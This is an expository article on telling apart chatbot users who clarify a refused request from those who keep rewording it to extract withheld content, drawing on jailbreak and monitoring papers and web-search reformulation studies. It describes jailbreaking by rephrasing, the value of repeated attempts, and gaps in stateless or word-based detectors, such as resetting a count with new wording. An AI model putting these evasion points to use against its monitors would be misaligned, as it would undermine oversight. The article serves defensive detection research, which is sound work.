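# Detecting repeated attempts to extract refused content from how users rephrase their requests

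## Refusals, repeated requests and what a detector can see

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse some. People who are refused often rephrase the request and try again. Some are clarifying a harmless request that the model misread. Others still want exactly what the model withheld and are looking for a wording that works. The companies that run these models would like software to distinguish the two, because mistaking an honest user for an attacker punishes that user, while the opposite mistake lets an attacker keep trying until something gets through. Research on this problem is new. Web search logs provide older evidence about how people rephrase, but it is unclear how far that evidence applies to chatbots.

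### What a refusal is

A refusal is a model's reply or a filter's action that withholds what the user asked for on policy grounds. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists three ways this can happen. The model may write its own refusal as ordinary text, a check on the incoming request may fail and return an error code, or a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and prohibited, may halt the reply while the model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of this last kind, which Anthropic uses against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the user's message, then the reply in small batches as the words appear.

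Refusals in the model's own words are far more common than blocks by a safety filter, at least when the prompts are openly harmful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of the 3,200 cases, the model replied without providing what the prompt asked for, and in 2% a safety filter blocked the request. The models complied in the remaining 21%, mostly in full. Models withheld the content much more often for prompts about violent crime (95%) than for those seeking specialised advice (47%).

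Li and colleagues classified each reply by what it delivered, because a model may state a refusal and then supply the content, or agree and then withhold it. About one in ten refusals was also only implicit. Software that counts refusals must therefore interpret the replies first. When a classifier refuses a request, however, the programmer receives a machine-readable label.

About 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics or harm, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% said the model was unable to comply. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether a user drops the request or rephrases it. They did not test this, because they studied only the models' text.

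### Two users, one request

Suppose Ruth and Carl each ask a chatbot for the home address of a former colleague. Ruth needs to have court papers delivered to him, while Carl wants to turn up at his door. They type the same first message, the model refuses both, and both write again.

Published policy supports the first refusal. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to withhold private information about people even when it is available online. In a similar worked case, a user asks for a mayor's contact details, receives the office number, and replies that they meant the mayor's personal mobile. The model should decline again, offer the public office details, and invite the user to explain the purpose so that it can help through official channels.

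Under such a policy, the chatbot withholds the address even after Ruth explains why she wants it. But knowing her reason, it can suggest a professional process server, who can find the man and hand him the papers without the chatbot disclosing anything. Carl has no use for a process server. So a detector has to classify the second message rather than decide who deserves the address. The message is either a benign clarification, which supplies new information about a harmless need, or persistent probing, which still seeks the content that the model refused.

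The first message reveals almost nothing about why a user is asking. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, lists the probability of harm "given a plausible set of reasons behind a request" among the things to weigh. Ruth and Carl make the same request, and the plausible reasons for it include both of theirs, as well as wanting to send a birthday card. The model cannot always narrow these down by asking. OpenAI tells its models to refuse once a user states an illicit intent, but never to ask about intent to decide whether to comply. The evidence has to come from what users volunteer and what they do next.

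What distinguishes Ruth from Carl once each has written again, and what still distinguishes them when Carl changes his wording, perhaps by borrowing a story about court papers?

### Jailbreaks and the value of another try

If Carl rewrites his message to get past the refusal, he is attempting a jailbreak. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack by the system's own user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The definition depends on the user's purpose and requires no particular trick, so plain rewording qualifies if its aim is to defeat the refusal. The same sentence from Ruth may not, because her purpose may be different.

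The word can also mean either an attempt or a success. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, point out that some datasets label a conversation a jailbreak when malicious intent appears anywhere in it, and others only when the model produces the prohibited content. If Carl asks six times and never gets the address, his conversation is a jailbreak under the first rule but safe under the second. A detector of persistent probing needs the first rule, because it should flag the conversation before he succeeds.

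Repetition works, which is one reason to watch for it. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a way to score conversations for attacks, reports a finding by Yang and colleagues that jailbreaks over several turns do about as well as repeated draws from single-message attacks. The probability of success after $k$ attempts follows

$$P(k) = A - B\,e^{-ck},$$

where $A$ is a ceiling and $c$ governs how fast the attacker approaches it. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, by a constant factor of $e^{-c}$. The early retries are therefore the valuable ones, and a detector that waits for a long run of them gives away most of what it was meant to protect.

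*Peak + Accumulation* infers that persistence is a better signal than any pattern of escalation. That seems right but incomplete, because Ruth may persist too. If the model misunderstands her twice, she will write three times. Counting all messages therefore cannot separate her from Carl. The detector has to count only the messages in which the user is still trying to get the address, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which ones those are.

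### Detectors with and without memory

Write $x_t$ for the user's $t$-th message. A stateless detector judges each request without memory of earlier ones, so its verdict depends on that message alone:

$$v_t = C(x_t).$$

A stateful detector also consults a stored record of earlier requests, $S_{t-1}$, and updates the record after each message:

$$v_t = C(x_t, S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t).$$

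The record starts empty, and the update can take in the outcome of the message, refused or answered, along with its text.

The simplest useful record is a count. Let $S_t$ be the number of refused requests for the colleague's address, and let $C$ raise an alarm when a new request for it arrives and the count is already two. The stateful detector then flags Carl's third message, even if it is courteous and unremarkable on its own. A stateless detector that passes such a message once will pass it every time, because the same input always yields the same verdict. Even a stateful detector can't distinguish Ruth from Carl if their records and next messages are identical, whatever the choice of $C$.

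Actual systems store more than a count. The detector built by Hu and colleagues keeps the conversation itself. It uses all the turns up to $t$ to estimate the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and can raise an alarm the first time the estimate crosses a threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) instead proposes storing a compact summary, with variables for how far the topic has drifted, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening.

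How far back a monitor's record goes matters as much as what it contains. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses "standard monitor" for one that reads the current request and the conversation around it. Such a monitor has a memory by the definition above, but only within that conversation. The paper reserves "stateful" for a monitor that also retrieves related requests from other conversations and accounts. *Magnet* (2026), which concerns misuse across sessions, likewise criticises existing defences for becoming sophisticated within a conversation but discarding the longer history when it ends. Some of Anthropic's monitoring does look beyond single conversations. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for account-level problems, because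 some misuse is visible only in aggregate.

The record of a refusal can disappear even within one conversation. After a classifier refusal, Anthropic tells programmers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or to clear the history, before the conversation continues. The next request may then contain no trace of the refused one, and a detector that relies on the submitted transcript would miss the earlier attempt unless the company kept its own record. The same guide also recommends that programmers automatically send refused requests to another Claude model, so a repeated request in the log may come from software rather than from a user asking again.

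*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how a detector that reads each message on its own can miss the build-up to a prohibited request. It used 500 artificial conversations of five messages each, which moved in stages from an innocuous opening to an explicitly malicious final message. One such classifier flagged 96% of the conversations, but in most of them it reacted only to the last message. If the attacker had stopped one message earlier, it would have missed 71%. A second classifier, also without memory, flagged every conversation, typically by the second message. This result is weak support for stateless detection, because the conversations all followed a template and the classifier had learned the template's stock phrases, which an attacker writing freely would not use.

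Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems with people instead of templates. Their earlier system judged the user's input and the model's output separately, and paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in it over 695,000 queries. In a replacement that judged each output together with its input, testers found 2 over 226,000 queries, a little under half the rate. Context may not explain the whole difference, because two is a small number and the replacement also used a larger model to check the outputs.

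### Recall and false alarms

Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real extraction attempts the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Recall and the false-positive rate are hard to interpret separately. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) includes a classifier that flagged every conversation in the test, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 100%. Its accuracy was still 63%, because about 63% of the test conversations were harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are extraction attempts, is different in live traffic and determines how many alarms are false.

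The same test compared the two kinds of detector more directly than any of the experiments above. A detector named JDPI scored each user message alone, then together with all of the user's earlier messages. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged any of its messages.

| What JDPI read | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| All the user's messages so far | 95.8% | 22.0% |

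Memory raised recall by about two percentage points, but its main effect was to cut the false-positive rate by more than half. The rate without memory was so high partly because the counting rule gives a detector another chance to err at every message. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Earlier messages can also explain a later one that would look alarming by itself, which is what Ruth needs. Still, JDPI with memory flagged more than one in five harmless conversations, and the test replayed fixed conversations, so no attacker could adapt.

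### Why search logs bear on the problem

A search log typically records what someone typed, when, which results they opened and what they typed next. Researchers can therefore see what people do when a system does not give them what they want, on a larger scale than in any laboratory study. People change a word, add detail, drop a term or give up. Chatbot users do the same after a refusal, so knowing how ordinary people search helps avoid mistaking ordinary behaviour for an attack.

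The main limit is that ordinary search engines seldom refuse. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in the data used to train language models, divides them into things a model should not do and things it cannot do. Most failures in a search log belong with the "cannot" cases, because the page did not exist or the query did not match it. Nobody is trying to stop the searcher, who therefore has no reason to disguise what they want. We can therefore learn a good deal from the logs about how Ruth might rewrite a request, but much less about how Carl might.

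A refused user is probably most like a searcher looking at an empty results page when the refusal gives no reason, because neither can tell whether the system understood the request. The comparison is weaker when the refusal explains why a stranger should not have the colleague's address, because a user who then asks for it again already knows the objection.

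## Reformulation: when one query is a rewrite of another

A detector that counts Carl's attempts to get the address has to recognise his second request as a version of his first. Researchers who study how people rewrite search queries face the same task. A reformulation is a later query or message that changes an earlier one to try to get a better result. *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs* (Huang and Efthimiadis, 2009) adds the condition that both queries address the same information need. If someone searches for "pizza seattle" and then "sausage pizza seattle", the second query is probably a reformulation, but if they then search for a plumber, that is a new query.

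### Repeats and related queries

A repeated query has exactly the same words as the one before it. Huang and Efthimiadis ran a classifier over 36 million AOL search queries and found 14.9 million repeats but only 3.4 million reformulations. Many of the repeats were probably not new attempts. People who had clicked a result the first time were about ten times as likely to click again as not to, which suggests they were returning to a page they already knew. The median gap between a query and its repeat was one second, so software may have sent some of them. With a chatbot, an exact repeat is more likely to be a second try, because the same request can get a different reply.

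Follow-ups on the same topic are harder to classify. Someone who searches for "american airlines" and then "delta airlines" may be comparing fares, which is one information need, or looking up two companies for unrelated reasons. Huang and Efthimiadis use this pair to show that even people can't always decide. Their classifier marked 28 pairs as reformulations that they had labelled otherwise by hand, but on review they considered 27 of the 28 debatable. Users in these logs weren't hiding anything, yet it was sometimes impossible to tell from the text whether they still wanted the same thing.

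### Three ways to classify a rewrite

Jansen, Booth and Spink (2009), in *Patterns of Query Reformulation During Web Searching*, sorted about 1.5 million queries into six states. The queries came from one day in May 2005 on Dogpile, a search engine that combined the results of several others. A program compared each query with the same user's previous one, checking which words the two shared, which was longer, and whether the user had clicked a suggested query or switched to another collection, such as images.

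| State | Rule | Example | Share of queries that were not new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | First query, or no word in common with the previous one | "how come" | – |
| Assistance | The user clicked a suggested query | "how come eminem" → "how come d12" | 22% |
| Content change | Same query, different collection | "how come d12", moved from video to images | 12% |
| Generalization | Fewer words, at least one in common | "yahoo stock price" → "price yahoo" | 17% |
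| Reformulation | Same number of words, at least one in common | "how come d12" → "git up d12" | 23% |
| Specialization | More words, at least one in common | "how come" → "how come eminem" | 26% |

The generalization example is from Huang and Efthimiadis, and the others are from the Dogpile log. The shares for generalization and specialization include queries in which the user also replaced a word, though Jansen and colleagues counted those separately. They call only one state "reformulation", although generalizations and specializations are usually reformulations in the wider sense. New queries made up 63% of the total.

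These states describe a query's words better than the user's aim. Someone who shortens "yahoo stock price" to "price yahoo" probably still wants the same number, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that fewer words do not always mean a more general aim. A user who went from "how come d12" to "git up d12" seems to have wanted a different song by the same group, but the program counted the second query as a rewrite. It also made the opposite mistake. When one user searched in turn for reptiles, snake, cobra, king cobra and usa snakes, the program treated successive queries as new topics wherever they had no word in common.

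Such errors were rare overall. Jansen and colleagues checked 1,000 queries by hand and found 48 in the wrong category, most often because a user had typed the same word for two different topics. But most queries in the log were new, and a program can classify many of those correctly without interpreting any rewrites.

Jansen and colleagues also tried to predict each change from the ones before it. Their best models, which used the previous one or two states, were right 28% to 40% of the time overall. Users typically narrowed a query early in a session and reworded it later, as Jansen explains in *If at first you don't succeed, let the search engine try* (2009), a Pennsylvania State University press release. Still, ordinary searchers are hard to predict, so an unusual sequence of changes is weak evidence that a user has bad intentions.

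Huang and Efthimiadis use a finer classification, with 13 types of change to the text.

| Type | Earlier query | Later query |
|---|---|---|
| Word reorder | seattle pizza palace | pizza seattle palace |
| Whitespace and punctuation | wal mart, tomatoprices | walmart tomato prices |
| Remove words | yahoo stock price | price yahoo |
| Add words | eastlake home | eastlake home price index |
| URL stripping | Yahoo's full web address | yahoo |
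| Stemming | running over bridges | run over bridge |
| Form acronym | personal computer | pc |
| Expand acronym | pda | personal digital assistant |
| Substring | is there spyware on my computer | is there spywa |
| Superstring | nevada police rec | nevada police records 2008 |
| Abbreviation | shortened dict | short dictionary |
| Word substitution | easter egg search | easter egg hunt |
| Spelling correction | reformualtion | reformulation |

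Several of these types are repairs, such as fixing a typo or expanding an acronym. Someone who makes a repair almost certainly wants what they wanted before, but the repair doesn't show why they want it. Huang and Efthimiadis make a similar point about logs in general, which record actions without the intent behind them. If a user clicks nothing, for instance, the results may have been useless, or the answer may have been visible on the results page.

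On about 9,000 pairs of queries that Huang and Efthimiadis had labelled by hand, the classifier was right about 98% of the pairs it marked as reformulations, but it found only 61% of the reformulations. They examined 200 of the 962 it had missed. In 60, the user had made several kinds of change at once, and in 32 a rule was too narrow, such as a spelling rule that allowed only two wrong characters. The other 108 were what they call semantic rephrasings, such as "how to calculate nutritional values" followed by "weight watchers calculator". If that sample is typical, about a fifth of all the reformulations were rephrasings that the rules could not catch. These users had no refusal to get around, so a detector shouldn't treat a thorough rewording as suspicious in itself, even though Carl would do the same to escape a rule based on words.

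Sloan, Yang and Wang (2015), in *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding*, classify each term as retained, removed or added by the user, rather than classifying the whole query. One of their example sessions begins with "gun control opinions", followed by "gun control us government". The user retained "gun" and "control", removed "opinions", and added "us" and "government". Three queries later the user typed "gun violence us", and the loss of "control" marks a shift in what they wanted to know.

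Across 3,467 pairs of consecutive queries, users kept 2.1 terms on average, removed 1.1 and added 1.2. In a third of the pairs, the later query contained every term of the earlier one. The sessions came from a research exercise in which participants searched set topics, so the averages may differ in everyday use. Sloan and colleagues chose these data because they include the pages and summaries that participants saw, which can reveal where a new term came from. In the gun control session, for example, "us government" appeared in the document the user had just clicked. Users may also pick up terms from a refusal. If the chatbot mentions legal reasons for wanting an address, "legal" in the next message may describe the user's own circumstances or echo the reply.

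Suppose Ruth and Carl both type "former colleague home address" into a search engine. Ruth then adds "court papers" and Carl adds "birthday card". Jansen and colleagues would label both changes as specialization, and Huang and Efthimiadis would label both as added words. Sloan and colleagues would record that each user kept four terms and added two. Their scheme at least isolates the added terms, where a benign clarification would have to put its new information, but no classification of the wording can show whether that information is true.

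### Measuring the overlap

Categories are coarse, so researchers also measure how much of a query survives in a later one. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, a study of long search sessions on Microsoft's Bing, used

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|},$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of terms in the two queries and $|A\cap B|$ is the number that match. They first removed stop words, which are very common words such as "the". The result is 1 when every term matches and 0 when none does. Two terms match if they meet any of these conditions:

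- They are identical.
- Their edit distance is less than two, which means that inserting, deleting or replacing a single character turns one into the other, as with "adress" and "address".
- They have the same lemma, or dictionary form, as "ran" and "run" do.
- Their meanings are close enough in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy from general to specific.

For the WordNet condition, Hassan and colleagues used a measure by Wu and Palmer:

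$$\text{wup}(s,t)=\frac{2\,d(c)}{d(s)+d(t)}.$$

Here $c$ is the most specific category that contains both $s$ and $t$, and $d$ is depth in the hierarchy, counted from 1 at the top. The terms match if the score is above 0.5. Two terms at depth 8 whose closest common category is at depth 5 score $10/16$, or about 0.63, so they match even if they name different things. The condition also misses some synonyms, because WordNet doesn't contain every word and phrase people use.

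The matching rule can change the result a great deal. "Easter egg search" and "easter egg hunt" share two of their three terms, which gives $2/(3+3-2)=0.5$. Since WordNet lists "search" and "hunt" as synonyms, the full measure gives $3/(3+3-3)=1$.

The choice of which earlier query to compare against also matters. The classifications above compare each query with the one just before it, while Hassan and colleagues compared every query with the first one in the session. The gun control session ended with "law center to prevent gun violence". Counting only identical terms, that query has an overlap of 0.33 with the query before it but only 0.14 with the first. A series of small changes can therefore produce a query very different from the first. For a detector of persistent probing, the natural comparison is with the request that the model refused, however many messages ago that was.

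High overlap suggests that the user is still on the same subject, but it can't distinguish Ruth from Carl. Each of their second searches keeps all four original terms and adds two, so both score $4/(4+6-4)=0.67$.

### Where a session ends

All of these comparisons need a limit on how far back to look, and researchers usually use a time-out. Hassan and colleagues ended a session when the user had been idle for more than 30 minutes. People can do several unrelated things in half an hour, so the researchers then tested whether consecutive queries belonged to the same topic. Two queries stayed together only if they were no more than ten minutes apart and shared a top-ten result, a website in the top ten, or a word other than a stop word. The researchers ignored sites such as Wikipedia, which turn up for almost any topic.

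Jansen and colleagues ended a session when a user's next query had no word in common with the previous one, regardless of the time between them. This rule divided the activity of 534,507 users into 964,780 sessions, about 72% of which contained a single query. Some of those queries were probably part of a longer search in which the user had changed every word.

If a session ends whenever the words change completely, no session can contain a complete rewording, so studies of such sessions will overstate how much people keep to their original words. Hassan and colleagues' topic test reduces this problem, because two queries can lead to the same page without sharing a word. The problem would be worse for a misuse detector with a word-based rule, because Carl could reset its count just by choosing new words.

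Jones and Klinkner, who studied Yahoo's search logs, asked whether time-outs find the right boundaries. Their later patent, *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs* (Klinkner and Jones, 2011), defines a goal as a single information need, which may take several queries, and a mission as a wider need that may include several goals. In one of their examples, a user with the mission of finding hikes near San Francisco typed ten queries over about an hour. The user searched for trails in general, then a particular reserve, then trails again, then several parks. No gap between queries was much longer than 20 minutes, so a 30-minute time-out would have put all five goals into one session.

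The text of the queries was a much better guide than the time between them. According to Huang and Efthimiadis, Jones and Klinkner's best time-out, five minutes, was right 63% of the time, while edit distance alone was right 85% of the time. A combination of features reached 87%. These figures exclude exact repeats, which are trivial to detect. The patent's baseline for finding boundaries between goals is 63.1%, so the best time-out seems to have added nothing. For boundaries between missions, the best single feature in the patent was the number of words in common, which was right 79% of the time against a baseline of 60%.

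Text was less useful for linking queries that were not next to each other. The best text feature in the patent was right 95.3% of the time about whether any two of a user's queries had the same goal, but the baseline was 94.8%, presumably because most pairs have different goals. Linking separated queries is the harder problem for a detector, since users leave a task and come back to it. Feild and Allan, in *Evaluating query log segmentation for frustration detection*, report that 16% of goals and 17% of missions were interleaved with others in Jones and Klinkner's sample of 312 user sessions. They also report that Jones and Klinkner's full classifier, which combined many features, was 97.2% accurate at identifying pairs with the same goal.

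Some queries with the same goal have no words in common. Klinkner and Jones give the example of "New York hairdresser" and "Tribeca salon". They propose linking such queries through other users' behaviour. If people search for one and then the other more often than chance would explain, the two are probably related. On their own, the patent's features of this kind were weak, and the best found goal boundaries with 67% accuracy. Similarity between the two sets of search results reached 79%.

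Accurate boundaries don't guarantee a good detector either. Feild and Allan wanted to recognise when users of a medical search system were frustrated, which requires knowing which queries belong to the same task. They found that the methods that grouped queries most accurately did not necessarily produce the groups on which their frustration detector worked best. They also point out that judgements about pairs can conflict. A classifier may link query 1 to both query 2 and query 3 but label queries 2 and 3 as unrelated. A program that counts Carl's attempts would have to resolve such conflicts to group his queries, and its count would depend on how it resolved them.

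### What changes in chat

A search engine usually treats each query separately, so a searcher who wants to change one detail has to retype the rest. This helps explain why users in the study by Sloan and colleagues kept about two thirds of their terms from one query to the next. A chatbot reads the earlier conversation, so its users can type only the change. If a model refuses to give Carl a former colleague's home address, he might reply "Just the street, then". The reply shares no words with his request, so the rule of Jansen and colleagues would start a new session, even though he is plainly still seeking what the model withheld. Ruth's "It's for serving court papers" would also have zero overlap. Neither message makes sense without the refused request, so a detector has to read each message together with the request it follows.

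Length causes other errors. Queries in the Dogpile log averaged 2.8 terms, while a chat message can run to several paragraphs. Suppose a refused request has six terms other than stop words, and the user repeats all six inside a story with 60 such terms. The overlap is

$$\frac{6}{6+60-6}=0.1,$$

although the user has asked for exactly the same thing again. The opposite can happen when people paste in documents. If two messages include the same letter of 200 terms, with five different terms of instruction in each, their overlap is $200/(205+205-200)$, or about 0.95. One might ask for a translation and the other for the sender's home address.

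Methods that link search queries without using their words are also harder to apply to chatbot conversations. A chatbot often returns no list of results to compare. A detector could compare the chatbot's replies instead, but refusals of unrelated requests may look alike. The behaviour of other users is also less useful, because long messages, unlike popular search queries, seldom recur word for word.

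A chat window provides a ready-made boundary, but a user can pursue several tasks in one window, return to it a week later, or continue the same task in a new window.

Follow-ups are a normal part of using a chatbot. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) analysed what people do after their first request in writing tasks, using conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A small group of behaviours accounted for most of the variation: users revised what they wanted, explored the text, asked questions, adjusted the style or added new content. Someone who has asked for a cover letter might turn it into an email, request other openings, ask what an employer would object to, make it more formal, or mention that they speak Spanish.

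Only some of these messages are reformulations. Asking for a more formal letter revises the original request in the hope of a better result, whereas asking what an employer would object to is a new question about the same letter. A search-log rule based on shared words would have trouble with both, because "more formal" may not repeat any words from the first message.

Mysore and colleagues also found that the kind of follow-up varied with the kind of writing. Normal conversations therefore look different from task to task, and a detector trained on one sort of task could misjudge another. They studied ordinary collaboration rather than refusals, so their findings can't show how people like Ruth respond when a model refuses their requests.

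## Struggling and exploring: why searchers keep rewriting queries

A program can recognise a rewritten query without identifying why the user rewrote it. Someone who types a third query may be unhappy with the first two sets of results, or may have liked them and want more. Search companies want to distinguish these cases so they can judge whether their engine is working, and their researchers have looked for patterns in the logs that separate them. Anyone trying to interpret a user's next message after a refusal would start from similar evidence.

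### The quick second query

Search engines long treated a click as a sign of success. Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, describe a search where that was misleading. A user typed "greenfield, mn accident", opened a result and stayed on the page for 36 seconds, long enough to count as satisfied under the usual 30-second standard. The user then typed "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota", which was the only sign that the first search had failed. The page described an accident from 2010, and the user was probably looking for one that had happened the day before.

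The researchers tested whether the next query is informative in general by pairing each query in a week of search logs with the same user's next query. They counted two queries as overlapping if they shared a word other than a stop word, and measured how often users clicked a result for the first query.

| Time until the next query | Clicks when no word was shared | Clicks when a word was shared |
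|---|---|---|
| Five minutes or less | 17% below average | 39% below average |
| More than five minutes | 24% above average | 29% above average |

Pairs of queries that came close together and shared a word had by far the fewest clicks. *Beyond Clicks* therefore treats a similar query within about five minutes as a sign that the first one left the user dissatisfied. The rule needs a time limit because, after longer gaps, users who reused a word had clicked about as often as those who didn't. Some of them may have read something useful and come back for more.

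The paper also gives a counterexample. Someone curious about celebrities may type "how tall is" followed by one name after another. The queries overlap and come quickly, and the user clicks nothing because the results page displays each height. This behavior suggests dissatisfaction, even though the user always gets the answer. None of these queries is a reformulation, since the user wants a different fact each time, but a program that compares words can't easily detect that. A parent who asks a chatbot which of ten household products are poisonous could look just as persistent.

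Better text analysis reduces such errors. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words. If a program first groups "new york city" into a single phrase, the queries share only one of two key phrases, which is closer to how a person sees them. Adding features like this raised the accuracy of recognising reformulations from 83% to 87%.

The researchers then asked judges to decide, for about 6,000 query pairs, whether the first query had satisfied the user. A classifier that used only the relation between the two queries agreed with the judges 79% of the time. A rule that counted a query as successful if the user spent at least 30 seconds on a clicked result agreed with them 56% of the time, and a classifier that used both kinds of information reached 84%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the judges could see the next query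 when they rated the first.

### Struggling or exploring

The celebrity searches are an odd case, but plenty of people type many related queries without struggling. The 2014 study by Hassan and colleagues tried to distinguish struggling sessions, in which the user has trouble finding specific information, from exploring sessions, in which the user pursues several sides of an open-ended topic.

One user in the Bing logs asked four questions about tax software, including "can you only use h & r block one year" and "do I have to buy new tax software every year". This was a struggling session, because the user was trying to find out much the same thing each time. In an exploring session, another user typed "career development advice", then "employment issues articles", "professional career advice" and "what is a resume".

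The researchers sampled 3,000 sessions from March 2013, each with at least three different queries on a common subject. They recruited judges online and showed them the queries, clicks and times for each session. The judges labelled about 40% as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some struggle, and could not judge the remaining 1%. For most of the analysis, the researchers counted the mixed sessions as exploring.

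When the judges decided whether searchers were struggling or exploring, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable by the usual conventions, but the judges still often disagreed, even though the searchers had no reason to hide what they wanted. Judging chatbot conversations would be harder because some users would be hiding it.

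The number of queries did not distinguish exploring sessions from struggling ones. Exploring users typed 4.50 different queries on average and struggling users typed 4.36, a difference small enough to be chance. All the sessions were long by design, so persistence may still be informative in general. But once someone has typed a few queries, we can learn little from a slightly longer run about why they are persisting.

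The relation between the queries was more revealing. Struggling users stayed close to their first query throughout the session, while exploring users moved steadily away from it. Exploring users also added and removed more terms. Struggling users replaced terms with related ones slightly more often, though that difference could also be due to chance. Hassan and colleagues interpret this as people repeatedly trying to find the right words for the same thing.

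Clicks took longer to distinguish the two groups. Both groups clicked about equally often on the first three queries, and exploring users clicked significantly more after that. Struggling users opened many results that turned out to be useless. They generally spent less time on the pages they opened, except after the last query, when many of them found what they wanted. A little under half of the struggling sessions succeeded completely, compared with more than three quarters of the exploring ones.

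The researchers trained a classifier on these and other features and gave it progressively more of each session.

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "exploring") | 64% |
| Text of the first query | 73.6% |
| Behaviour up to the first query | 74.2% |
| Behaviour up to the second query | 75.7% |
| Behaviour up to the third query | 80.4% |
| Whole session | 81.7% |

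The first query's text was useful because it indicated the topic and how other people had fared with the same query. People shopping for clothes were usually exploring, for example, while people looking for software to download were more often struggling. After the first query, the largest gain came with the third, when the classifier could compare several successive versions of a request. By the end of the session, the features describing changes between queries mattered most, ahead of clicks, topic and other users' behaviour.

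This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use similar features with a chatbot. Chatbots have no list of results to click, but the text of successive messages is still available, and in search, the text of the queries carried most of the information.

Hassan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their labels, however. The judges were outsiders who inferred each searcher's experience from the log. The classifier then learned from nearly the same information, so it may have learned to recognize what looks like struggling to a judge instead of actual struggling. A detector of persistent probing would have the same problem if its labels came from people reading transcripts, because it might learn which conversations look suspicious to a reviewer.

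### How struggling searches end

Many searchers who struggle eventually succeed. In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) collected nearly 7.5 million struggling searches from one week of Bing logs. Each had at least three queries on one topic, and for the first two the user either clicked nothing or left every page within ten seconds. They counted a search as successful if the user clicked a result of the last query and then did nothing else for at least 30 seconds. About 40% succeeded by this measure.

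The more queries a user had already typed, the more likely they were to type another, probably in part because less patient people had already left. At each step, users whose searches eventually failed were more likely to continue than those whose searches succeeded. Long runs of failed attempts are common among people with ordinary needs, so a company that treated a fifth attempt as abnormal in itself would misjudge many of them.

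One user wanted to watch a golf tournament live and typed four queries in under a minute.

1. "us open"
2. "us open golf"
3. "us open golf 2013 live"
4. "watch us open live streaming"

The third query had the wrong year. For the fourth, the user dropped the year and added "watch" and "streaming", which led to a page with the broadcast. Odijk and colleagues call a query like the fourth the pivotal query, the point at which a searcher stops struggling and starts making progress. They asked judges to identify it in 659 searches that appeared to have succeeded. When most of the judges agreed on the pivotal query, it was the last query in the search 62% of the time.

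These turning points were hard to detect automatically. Always choosing the last query was right 62.5% of the time, and a classifier that also used the length of the queries, the clicks and the timing was right 63.5% of the time. The classifier's advantage was larger, but still modest, on a measure that gives more weight to the less common answers. Users' rewrites before and after the pivotal query may look much alike, and a query is pivotal largely because it worked. The same difficulty would arise with a chatbot. If Carl's fifth wording gets him the address, a reviewer can identify it as the important one only after he has the address.

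### What searchers say about their own rewrites

All of these studies infer people's reasons from their behaviour. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Query Reformulation Behavior in Web Search*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) asked searchers for their reasons. Forty-three people in China used a browser extension that recorded their everyday searches for about a month. Within two days of each search, they explained why they had changed or ended each query. The final data contained 12,752 queries.

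Participants could answer that they had found enough information, had found nothing useful despite great effort, had thought of a better query for the same need, or had thought of something more interesting. Their answers depended on why they were searching.

| Reason | Searching out of interest | Searching to complete a task |
|---|---|---|
| Found enough information | 66% | 55% |
| Found nothing useful | 21% | 30% |
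| Thought of a better query | 9% | 11% |

So satisfaction was the most common reason for leaving a query, even in searches for a task. This is compatible with the five-minute rule, because the rule covers only similar queries that follow quickly, and those are more likely to reflect a failure. The participants' answers also covered times when they ended a search or moved to a new topic.

The participants also reported where they got the idea for each new query. In about 59% of cases, it came from neither the results page nor any page they had opened, and in the longest searches that share reached 87% by the end. The log doesn't record what people think of by themselves, so when a new word appears in a rewrite, it is often difficult to tell whether the user remembered a relevant detail or made one up.

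An earlier log study by some of the same researchers, *Investigating Query Reformulation Behavior of Search Users* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2019), analysed more than five million sessions on Sogou, a Chinese search engine. Rewrites that only added terms made up 14% of rewrites in two-query sessions, but 10% in sessions with five or more queries. Queries in long sessions were also shorter. The researchers suggest that people also search for a long time because they haven't worked out how to express what they want, and that the need may be quite simple. This is a plausible reading of the logs, but the researchers did not ask users about it. If it is right, some people who keep rewording a refused request do so because they express themselves poorly.

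### Effort that isn't struggle

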